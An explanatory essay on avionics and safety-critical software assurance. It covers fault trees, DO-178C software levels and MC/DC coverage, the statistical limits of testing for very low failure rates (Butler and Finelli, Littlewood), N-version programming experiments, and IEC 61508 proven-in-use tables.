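In an imaginary airliner, one computer, the command unit, moves the elevator. A second computer, the monitor, makes the same calculation and disconnects the command unit if the two disagree. The failure condition is an uncommanded full nose-down movement, which is catastrophic. It occurs only if the command unit gives a wrong output and the monitor fails to react. The command unit's hardware produces wrong outputs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the monitor's hardware fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. An automatic check confirms before each flight that both work, and the average flight lasts two hours. The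 probability that both fail on the same flight is therefore about (4 × 10⁻⁵) × (2 × 10⁻⁵), or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by two hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit.

If the monitor were checked only every 100 hours, a dead monitor would go unnoticed for about 50 hours on average. The result would be about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where they can and to shorten the time the others can go undetected.

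Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. If the two units shared a power supply, and a fault in it could make both give the same wrong answer, the design would break this rule whatever the supply's failure rate.

All of the rates in this tree belong to hardware. The FAA asks for constant rates from the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and prefers to take them from the service history of similar parts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that engineers allocate quantitative safety objectives only to hardware items in conventional aircraft systems. They leave out software partly because the guidelines for developing it "intentionally avoid" the idea of a failure probability. (Pai's own subject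 is trained models, which he does place in a fault tree.)

Analysts who follow ARP4761A can still draw a software error as an event in the fault tree, to see which other events it would have to combine with to cause the failure condition. They give the event a development assurance level instead of a probability, and it adds nothing to the condition's calculated probability.

### Development assurance levels

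A development assurance level (DAL) is a grade of development rigour from A to E. A function's level depends on how severe a condition it could cause or contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no safety effect. ARP4754B sets out how engineers assign a level to each function and then to the software and electronic hardware that carry it out.

The FAA's reason for grading development work is that engineers can test every state of a simple system but not of a complex one. A program that reads ten 16-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) possible input combinations, not counting its stored data. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions that show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected.

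Severity therefore determines both the numerical limit and the level. On the imaginary airliner, the hardware of the two units has to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the software has to meet the objectives for its level.

If one program could cause the catastrophic movement by itself, it would need level A. The level can be lower when the condition requires errors in two independent members, such as the command unit and the monitor. ARP4754B gives the designers two options:

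| Option | Command unit | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One member carries most of the burden | A | At least C |
| Both members share it | B | B |

Either unit could be the one at level A. The designers must also consider what could happen if either unit failed on its own. For example, a monitor that disconnected a healthy command unit at the wrong moment might cause a hazardous condition, and would then need level B even if the command unit had level A.

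To use either option, the designers have to show that a single development mistake, whether in the requirements or the code, can't affect both members. The FAA asks for a common mode analysis, which tests the assumption of independence by looking for shared specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance errors. The analysis produces a reasoned judgement, not a probability.

The options resemble the IEC 61508 rule that lets two independent SC 2 elements count as SC 3. In both systems, independence is worth about one grade. In June 2026, SAE International issued its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, a set of non-binding recommendations for putting ARP4754B into practice.

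### What DO-178C requires at each level

DO-178C has 71 objectives. They cover planning, development, verification, control of versions and changes, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, counts 43 objectives that concern verification. The number that applies depends on the software level, which is DO-178C's name for the DAL of a program:

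| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the author checks a piece of work, though a tool can sometimes do it instead. At levels C and D, only the quality assurance objectives require independence, for which staff outside the development team confirm that developers followed their plans. Levels A and B also require it for technical checks, such as whether the source code does what the design requires.

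Level B has seven more objectives than level C. One is decision coverage, and the other six concern whether the requirements, architecture and code suit the target computer and can be verified. Level A adds two more. One is modified condition/decision coverage. The other applies when the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, produces instructions that developers can't trace back to the source. They must then verify those instructions separately. Most of the extra work at level A comes from having to meet 12 more objectives with independence.

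The allowed probability for hardware is 100 times lower for catastrophic conditions than for hazardous ones. For software, the same step adds two objectives and 12 independent checks. DO-178C contains no claim that these additions make software fail 100 times less often, and such a claim would be hard to defend.

Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level. But a developer under IEC 61508 can omit a highly recommended technique if they document the reason.

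The objectives cover each stage of development, from general requirements to specific code. Developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, which describe what the program must do. They use these to derive an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for programmers to code from directly. Reviewers check each stage against the one before, and developers keep trace data showing which requirement each piece of code implements. Testers then run the compiled program to check that it meets the requirements.

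DO-178C comes close to the chain of demonstrations that Ladkin wanted IEC 61508 to adopt, although it accepts reviews and tests where he wanted rigorous proof. RTCA also publishes a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, and EASA expects applicants who use it to state which objectives they will satisfy with formal methods and how. Assessors therefore have grounds to ask what a proof was for, which Ladkin complained they fail to do under IEC 61508. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation by the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, lists early detection of defects and greater confidence among the reasons for using formal methods.

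The tests include both normal and abnormal values. Suppose a low-level requirement limits the elevator to 10 degrees of movement above 300 knots. Testers would try speeds on both sides of 300, as well as a negative speed, a missing reading and the largest number the input can hold. Such a test on the Ariane 5 inertial unit, with a velocity above 32,767, would have stopped the unit on the ground. The test might not have changed the outcome, because the engineers had already ruled out such a value.

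Developers also have to report "derived" requirements, which they add during design and can't trace to anything the system's designers asked for. Safety engineers then check whether these requirements affect the hazard assessment. This process would make it more likely that a decision to leave a conversion unprotected because of an assumed trajectory reached someone who knew the trajectory.

### Three kinds of coverage

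Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. Unexercised code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose and should be removed.

Ground spoilers are panels on top of a wing that rise after landing to help the aircraft slow down. A program might be required to raise them when the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the aircraft's weight is on the landing gear (C). If the expression "A and (B or C)" is true, the next statement in the code raises the panels.

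Statement coverage requires the tests to execute each statement at least once. A single test in which the expression is true meets this requirement. That test shows that the panels can rise, but not that they stay down when they should.

Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough, one with the panels armed and the wheels spinning, and one with the wheels spinning but the panels not armed. Neither test uses the weight signal, so the program would pass both even if the programmer had forgotten that signal and written "A and B".

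Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds the requirement that each condition must be shown to affect the outcome by itself. For each condition there must be a pair of tests in which that condition changes, the others stay the same, and the result changes. (DO-178C also accepts pairs in which another condition changes, if that change couldn't have affected the result.) Four tests are enough for the spoiler expression:

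| Test | A: armed | B: wheels spinning | C: weight on gear | Panels rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The two tests in each pair give different results, so each condition affects the outcome. A program that checked only "A and B" would fail test 4.

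Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests, so MC/DC saves few tests here. But for a decision with ten independent conditions, testing every combination would take 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can take as few as 11.

Using fewer tests can leave faults undetected. Suppose the programmer made the panels rise only when *exactly one* of B and C is true. All four tests would pass and MC/DC would be complete, but the panels would stay down in an ordinary landing, with the wheels spinning and the weight on the gear. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. For the faulty version "A and B", the first three tests achieve full MC/DC even though a condition is missing. In both cases the developers depend on testers to work out the right test from the requirement, which is why DO-178C makes coverage a check on requirements-based testing.

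### The refusal to give a rate

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces two passages from DO-178C that rule out converting this work into a failure rate. One explains that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so safety assessors can't use rates based on software levels the way they use hardware failure rates.

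The other passage concerns software reliability models, which predict failures from measurements such as the structure of a program or the rate at which testers find defects. The committee offered no guidance on these models because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

DO-178C doesn't treat software levels as failure rates, and an excellent reliability model wouldn't change that, because meeting a set of objectives doesn't measure failures. Its position on reliability models is a judgement on the methods that existed in 2011, and better methods could overturn it. During work on the previous edition, DO-178B (1992), the committee examined ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors. It hoped to set numerical requirements but gave up because it didn't trust the results. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*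 (2014) places reliability models under "Alternative Methods", together with exhaustive input testing and product service history.

An applicant can propose an alternative to DO-178C, but EASA requires it to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the alternative to match, so the applicant has to argue equivalence in terms of the same kinds of error and evidence that DO-178C covers.

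Some regulators go further and reject the idea of a likelihood for software failure. *Aviation Software*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, states that software risks "cannot be characterised in terms of likelihood", and notes that software fails consistently when it gets the same inputs. The second point is correct but doesn't justify the first, because such failures can still have an average rate, as they did at the imaginary chemical plant. DO-178C takes the more defensible position that nobody has a trustworthy way to obtain the rate. There are strong statistical reasons to think that testing can't establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

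Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* has a table that lists failure rates beside the software levels. Each rate is the limit for a failure condition, so the table does not mean that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Pai explains that the limit and the level are connected only because both depend on how severe that condition is.

ARP4754B's rule for independent members confirms that the levels aren't failure rates. If level C meant one failure in 100,000 hours, two independent level C members would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That is a tenth of the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition, yet ARP4754B doesn't accept two level C members for such a condition.

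### Does leaving software out treat its failures as impossible?

Hardware failures and development errors both contribute to the probability of a failure condition. If analysts compare only the hardware contribution with 10⁻⁹, they in effect count the contribution from development errors as zero.

Suppose the command unit and the monitor on the imaginary airliner run the same program, and an error in it moves the elevator once in 10 million flight hours. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit, but the fault tree still gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Software with weaknesses like this does enter service, as the A320's L104 software did according to EASA's original account.

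The FAA's definitions strengthen the objection. A failure condition is an effect caused by failures *or errors*. The rule requires the whole condition to be extremely improbable, so a calculation that includes only failures can't show compliance.

One reply is that a software level expresses confidence and was never meant to be a term in the sum. An FAA report on the reasoning behind DO-178C quotes the standard's purpose, which is to help produce software that performs its function "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets the airworthiness requirements. On this view, the claim is that developers have looked hard enough for dangerous errors, not that the probability of a software failure is zero. Leaving a term blank because nobody can estimate it differs from setting it to zero. This fairly describes what the engineers believe, but it doesn't fix the comparison with 10⁻⁹, because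 a reader can't tell from the calculation how large the blank term might be.

Defenders can also point to the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. If the design contains every single failure, a software error has to coincide with something else before it can cause a disaster. This argument works well when the monitor and the command unit run different programs, but it is much weaker when they run the same one. The FAA's definition of a failure excludes errors, although errors can cause failures, so a mistake in shared code doesn't clearly fall under the rule. The FAA does ask manufacturers to assess errors that could disable several channels at once, but for identical programs that assessment can rely on little except the rigour of level A development. The argument from design then depends on the argument from confidence, in the case where the safety assessor most needs a separate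 reason.

The most convincing way to defend this method is to concede that the sum of failure probabilities is incomplete. The FAA writes that its numerical values apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors and aren't accident-rate goals. Meeting 10⁻⁹ per flight hour isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen. On this view, the calculation is a test that the hardware and its redundancy must pass, and the manufacturer has to support the rest of the safety claim by other means.

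As with development errors, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots or mechanics. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the necessary actions don't overload them. Development errors are also human mistakes, made earlier and by different people, so it is at least consistent to leave them out of the probability calculation too.

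This answers the charge that the FAA believes software can't fail. It also means that nobody should quote 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the probability that the imaginary airliner's elevator will move by itself, because that figure covers only the hardware. The claim that the whole condition is extremely improbable also depends on how well level A development removes errors. The FAA's evidence for its method is that the safety achieved in service, with fail-safe design and a combination of numerical and qualitative guidance, "continues to be acceptable". That record covers the whole method, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from the software objectives rather than from redundancy, pilots and maintenance.

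## Why can testing not show that software fails once in a billion hours?

In principle, testers could measure a program's failure rate as manufacturers measure a relay's, by running copies until they fail, but showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way would take too long. DO-178C's committee distrusted the available methods of estimating software failure rates. The most direct method is to test the finished program, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates its limits.

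### A constant chance of failure per input

Butler and Finelli put numbers on the account of software failure as fixed faults meeting irregular inputs. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of being one that the program gets wrong. The program then survives one input with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it receives K inputs per hour for t hours, the probability that it fails at least once is

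1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Ktp), the formula engineers use for a part that fails at a constant rate of Kp per hour. So the program's hourly failure rate is its failure probability per input times the number of inputs per hour. A program that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour. If it gets one input in a billion wrong, it fails about once every 28,000 hours.

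Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the distinction between "random" and "systematic" failures misleading because the formula is the same for a worn relay and a faulty program.

Treating p as constant is a simplification. A program that stores data during a flight might be more likely to fail in the ninth hour than in the first. Butler and Finelli point out that this would make testing harder, because testers would have to estimate a separate probability for each stage of the flight.

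### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the flight has 360,000 inputs, so p, the probability of a wrong answer on one input, can be at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000. That is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one wrong answer in 360 trillion inputs.

A program that only just meets this requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

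Their requirement is ten times as strict as the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Even at the FAA's figure, 10,000 copies would run for about 11 years before the first failure, still too long for a test that must finish before the aircraft enters service.

Stopping a test at the first failure also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, since that failure may happen to come early or late. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a test, if designed to reject a good program only 5% of the time, would have a more than 50% chance of accepting a program with ten times the failure rate. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but raises the expected wait with 10,000 copies under test to 342 years.

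### The rule for tests without failures

Developers of safety-critical software usually hope to see no failures in the final test, so they need to know how long a clean run has to be. A program that fails each test with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. If this chance is 5% or less, a clean run would be surprising for such a program, so testers who see one can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p.

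Let α be the risk of a misleading clean run that testers will accept. They need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ p

The required number of tests is ln(20)/p, or about 3/p, for 95% confidence, and ln(100)/p, or about 4.6/p, for 99% confidence.

| Claim | Clean run for 95% confidence | Clean run for 99% confidence |
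|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Less than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Less than 1 failure in 1 million demands | 3 million demands | 4.6 million demands |
| Less than 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

Littlewood gives the same 99% figures for the first two claims, and *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million tests for the third. Testing can support modest claims, but a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests.

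Years of airline service don't provide enough evidence either. A successful aircraft type flies 300 million hours in its lifetime. If its software never failed in that time, the rule would support a claim of no more than one failure in 100 million hours, at 95% confidence. That failure rate is ten times what the FAA allows for a catastrophic condition, and the evidence for it would be complete only when the last aircraft retired.

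The rule also holds only if the test inputs occur with the same frequencies as in real use, each test is independent of the others, and the testers recognise wrong answers. The program must stay the same during testing and afterwards, because a run without failures gives no evidence about a version edited later.

### What the engineers believed beforehand

The rule ignores everything except the test, but engineers who have spent five years reviewing a program have reasons to trust it before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini took account of such reasons in 1993 by using Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revise it as results come in. According to Littlewood, they concluded that a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours without one.

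Suppose that before the test, engineers think the program has an even chance of running for b hours without failing, and that their beliefs about its failure rate follow an exponential distribution. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, they give it an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours. If they had no prior reason to trust the program, b is near zero, so they give it an even chance of running for about another t₀ hours, which is Littlewood and Strigini's result. Their estimate of the chance of failure in the next 10 hours is then 10 ÷ (t₀ + 10), so they need about 10 billion failure-free hours to bring it down to 10⁻⁹, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation.

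Suppose the engineers want even odds that the program will survive a billion hours, and they can test it for only 10,000 hours. Then b has to be 999,990,000 hours before the test starts. The test contributes one part in 100,000 of the final figure, and the rest comes from what the engineers already believed. The test can't show whether that belief is well founded.

### Extrapolating from debugging

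During debugging, a development team runs the program, fixes the faults it finds and runs the program again, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model is a formula that engineers fit to this trend to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Because the model uses evidence from the whole of debugging, it might seem to need much less testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment that Nagel and Skrivan (1982) ran at Boeing for NASA. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. Nagel and Skrivan had found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly as they removed errors, and a later NASA study, *An experiment in software reliability*, found a similar pattern in radar-tracking programs. On the fitted line for this program, each fix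 cuts the failure probability by a factor of about four.

If the line continued down to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or about once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug alone ranges from about 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures rest on the generous assumption that a trend measured over six fixes holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

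Growth models can't avoid this because debugging has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood gives data from a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure it had reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average it had reached after 130. He also cites Adams's study of IBM software, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

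Littlewood's other objection applies even to modest targets. A fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and the earlier trend does not show whether the latest fix did so. For safety-critical software, he suggests treating the program after each fix as a new program and counting only the running time without failures since then. The rule for tests without failures then applies again.

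### Separately written versions

N-version programming is an attempt to give software the benefit of redundancy. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, the probability that at least two fail on a given input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the voted system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Testing could support the one-in-a-million figure for each version in a few weeks or months.

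The calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that if they don't, the same three versions could fail together in an hour with a probability anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and weren't allowed to discuss the project. A program entered the experiment once it passed 200 randomly generated tests, which were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

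They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests. The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000 inputs.

If the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which understates the result, because 1,255 is 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

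Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

Versions of a program can fail together without containing identical mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each version gets a random tenth of those wrong, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000. Littlewood explains that even teams with nothing in common produce versions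 that fail together in this way.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, about 18 times lower than for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied an improvement of around 600 times, so a designer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

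### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. They argued that it measured casual classroom programming, with too little testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They said their own experiment, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, had produced different results because it followed a stricter process. In that experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

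In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that the Los Angeles team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't show independence. They also argued that the stricter process reduced diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms. The criticism that the programmers were students applied to all of these university experiments, and one of Knight and Leveson's participants with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

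Their best reply is that another experiment reached the same result. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The programs were developed by a method close to the one used in Los Angeles, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics may still be right that a better process leads to fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and didn't mean that the technique never works. But designers who want to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour need to know *how often* the versions will fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no coincident failure.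 The designers might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷. To discover the mistake, they would have to test the voted system for as long as they would have tested a single program.

AI coding tools have made extra versions easier to produce, which has revived interest in the technique. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 23 AI models in place of students, and found that voting was more reliable on average than using a single program. As in 1986, an average improvement doesn't show how often versions fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that differences in syntax or meaning don't show whether programs fail independently either.

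### Slow systems and fast computers

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected test time is R × K × t ÷ P, where R is the time it takes to test one input and P is the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours. A program that receives few inputs has a small K, so it needs fewer tests, and if each test is quick the total time can be short. With R at a tenth of a second and the same requirement of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours, the expected times are:

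| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They didn't think this would help much with real-time control. A flight-control program needs at least about ten inputs a second. Programs that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, so R rises as K falls. Testers also have to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

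Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, which weakens part of the argument. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* reports a simple test environment that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a million cores would need about two months to run the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tests that must all pass to give 99% confidence in a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per test. A flight-control program would probably run more slowly, and because of its stored data, testing single inputs would be a poor substitute for testing whole flights. Even so, the number of tests is no longer clearly impractical for a small program.

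The realism of the tests is a more lasting obstacle. Suppose that one flight hour in 100 million includes a situation that the program always mishandles and that the simulator's builders didn't think of. The program's failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition, yet the program will pass every simulated test, however many cores run them. To rule this out, testers would need to know which conditions occur as rarely as once in a billion hours, and how often each one occurs. Simulated Ariane 4 flights, for example, could not have exposed the number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5.

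A person can't check a program's answers to 10¹⁵ inputs, so the testers need a reference program to compare against, like the one Knight and Leveson used. If the reference contains the same mistake as the program under test, both give the same wrong answer and the test passes. The testers would have to show that this happens less than once in 10¹⁵ inputs, which is as hard as the original problem.

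### The rate exists even if nobody can show it

The argument assumes that software has a failure rate, the p in the first formula. The result concerns what testing can demonstrate about that rate before a system enters service. Any program used under stable conditions has some value of p, which is zero if the program has no faults. A fault-free program may be flying today, but a feasible test couldn't distinguish it from one that fails once in 100 million hours, because both would almost certainly pass.

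Littlewood makes the same distinction between the reliability engineers can achieve and the reliability they can evaluate in advance. He notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, but that learning this from use is very different from claiming it beforehand.

The result doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't depend on the number of tests. Littlewood cautions that the proof might contain an error or the specification might be wrong, and in either case engineers would know nothing about the true failure rate. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can compare methods such as formal verification and N-version programming only on software that fails often enough to observe, so engineers must choose between these methods by extrapolating or by reasoning without experiments.

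Butler and Finelli saw two options for life-critical software. Regulators could relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or give up trying to establish reliability by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote, but civil aviation has in effect taken the second.

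## When can software be given a failure probability?

Testing can't confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but most safety functions have much less demanding targets. A SIL 2 trip may fail on as many as one demand in 100, and about 300 failure-free tests support that figure at 95% confidence. Engineers disagree about whether to assign such a number to software even when they can run enough tests, and some think the number is meaningless.

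### Does the probability mean anything?

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the number so that it fits systematic failures. For each input d, a program gives a right or a wrong answer, and it gives the same answer every time. Let Corr(d) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f(d) be the relative frequency with which the input arrives in use. The probability of failure on demand is the combined frequency of the inputs that the program gets wrong:

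pfd = Σ f(d) × (1 − Corr(d))

Whether a program handles a given input correctly is not random, so all the uncertainty comes from which inputs it receives. Suppose a trip program handles every pressure surge correctly except those that arrive during a sensor's self-test. If one surge in 1,000 arrives during a self-test, the probability of failure on demand is 0.001. At a plant whose sensors test themselves 20 times as often, the same program has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.02.

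The paper started a dispute on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. Some subscribers wrote that software doesn't fail, and others that its failures are deterministic and so have nothing to do with probability. Littlewood replied that nobody knows when the inputs that trigger a failure will arrive, an argument he had first published thirty years earlier. He added that when the public asks how safe a system is, an engineer doesn't answer the question by saying that the company follows good practice.

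One step of this argument is Littlewood's claim that probability is the only candidate for treating uncertainty quantitatively. Jensen, who had spent decades on military systems, objected in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015) that combat is irregular and competitive, and that few of the software failures it causes behave like draws from a stable distribution. This is a good objection for a weapon system, because an enemy who discovers an input that the program mishandles will send it again. It matters much less for a trip on a chemical reactor, because nobody chooses the surges it responds to.

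Leveson argues more broadly in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that no one can accurately predict the likelihood of an accident, because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use a system over time. She also argues that almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, often incomplete ones. In such an accident the program did what its requirements specified, so an analyst who counts software failures would miss it.

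Leveson's main example is the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official risk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson and her colleagues analysed the same helicopter with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions even when no component has broken. They found realistic scenarios leading to every failure the assessment had rated improbable. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from people who promote the method. Realistic scenarios can also be rare. But the assessors had no good grounds for "improbable" either, and Leveson would replace their guess at a frequency with a rating of how strong the available controls are.

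Ariane 5 shows where Leveson and Littlewood disagree. The inertial units shut down as their specification required, so an analyst who scored them against the specification would record no failure, while one who scored them against what the rocket needed would record a failure on every flight along that trajectory. Nothing in the formula ties Corr to a written specification, so the probability can include mistakes in requirements. In practice, though, testers get their reference answers from the requirements, so the probability they measure leaves those mistakes out. Leveson's objection therefore counts against most of the figures produced so far, but it doesn't show that the quantity is meaningless.

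Standards committees have mostly taken neither side. IEC 61508 deliberately omits probabilities of systematic failure, and DO-178C's committee cited a lack of confidence in the available methods. Littlewood suspects another reason in the case of DO-178C. He wrote that applicants could measure something, but the results would fall so far short of what aviation needs that nobody wants to collect them.

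Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, notes that regulators still often require engineers to state a failure rate for the whole system, although there are accepted limits on what anyone can demonstrate for its software. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby calls this a conundrum. Nobody can rule out hazards with certainty in an uncertain environment, so the top-level claims have to be probabilities, but engineers support them with work aimed at showing that the software is correct.

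### The table in Annex D

IEC 61508 contains one way to give software a failure probability. Annex D of Part 7, which is advisory, sets out the statistics behind a proven-in-use claim under Route 2S. IEC describes the annex as initial guidance for existing software, such as operating systems and compilers, and restricts its use to people competent in statistics.

The calculation for a function that acts on demand has the same conditions as the rule for tests without failures: representative inputs, independent runs and an adequate way of detecting failures. Annex D also requires more than 100 runs. An operator can combine experience from several sites only if they all ran the identical version of the software, used it in a similar way and had an effective system for reporting failures.

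Given all that, Annex D lists the failure-free history that each SIL requires:

| Level | Demands, 99% confidence | Demands, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 460 | 300 | 4.6 million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 4,600 | 3,000 | 46 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 46,000 | 30,000 | 460 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 460,000 | 300,000 | 4.6 billion | 3 billion |

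The 46,000 demands for SIL 3 come from applying the rule to a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, which gives ln(100) ÷ 0.0001, or about 46,052.

Field use would rarely supply such a record. The pressure in the imaginary vessel runs away once in eight years, so a thousand identical plants would take 368 years to accumulate 46,000 demands. If each simulated demand takes five minutes, one test rig would finish in about 160 days.

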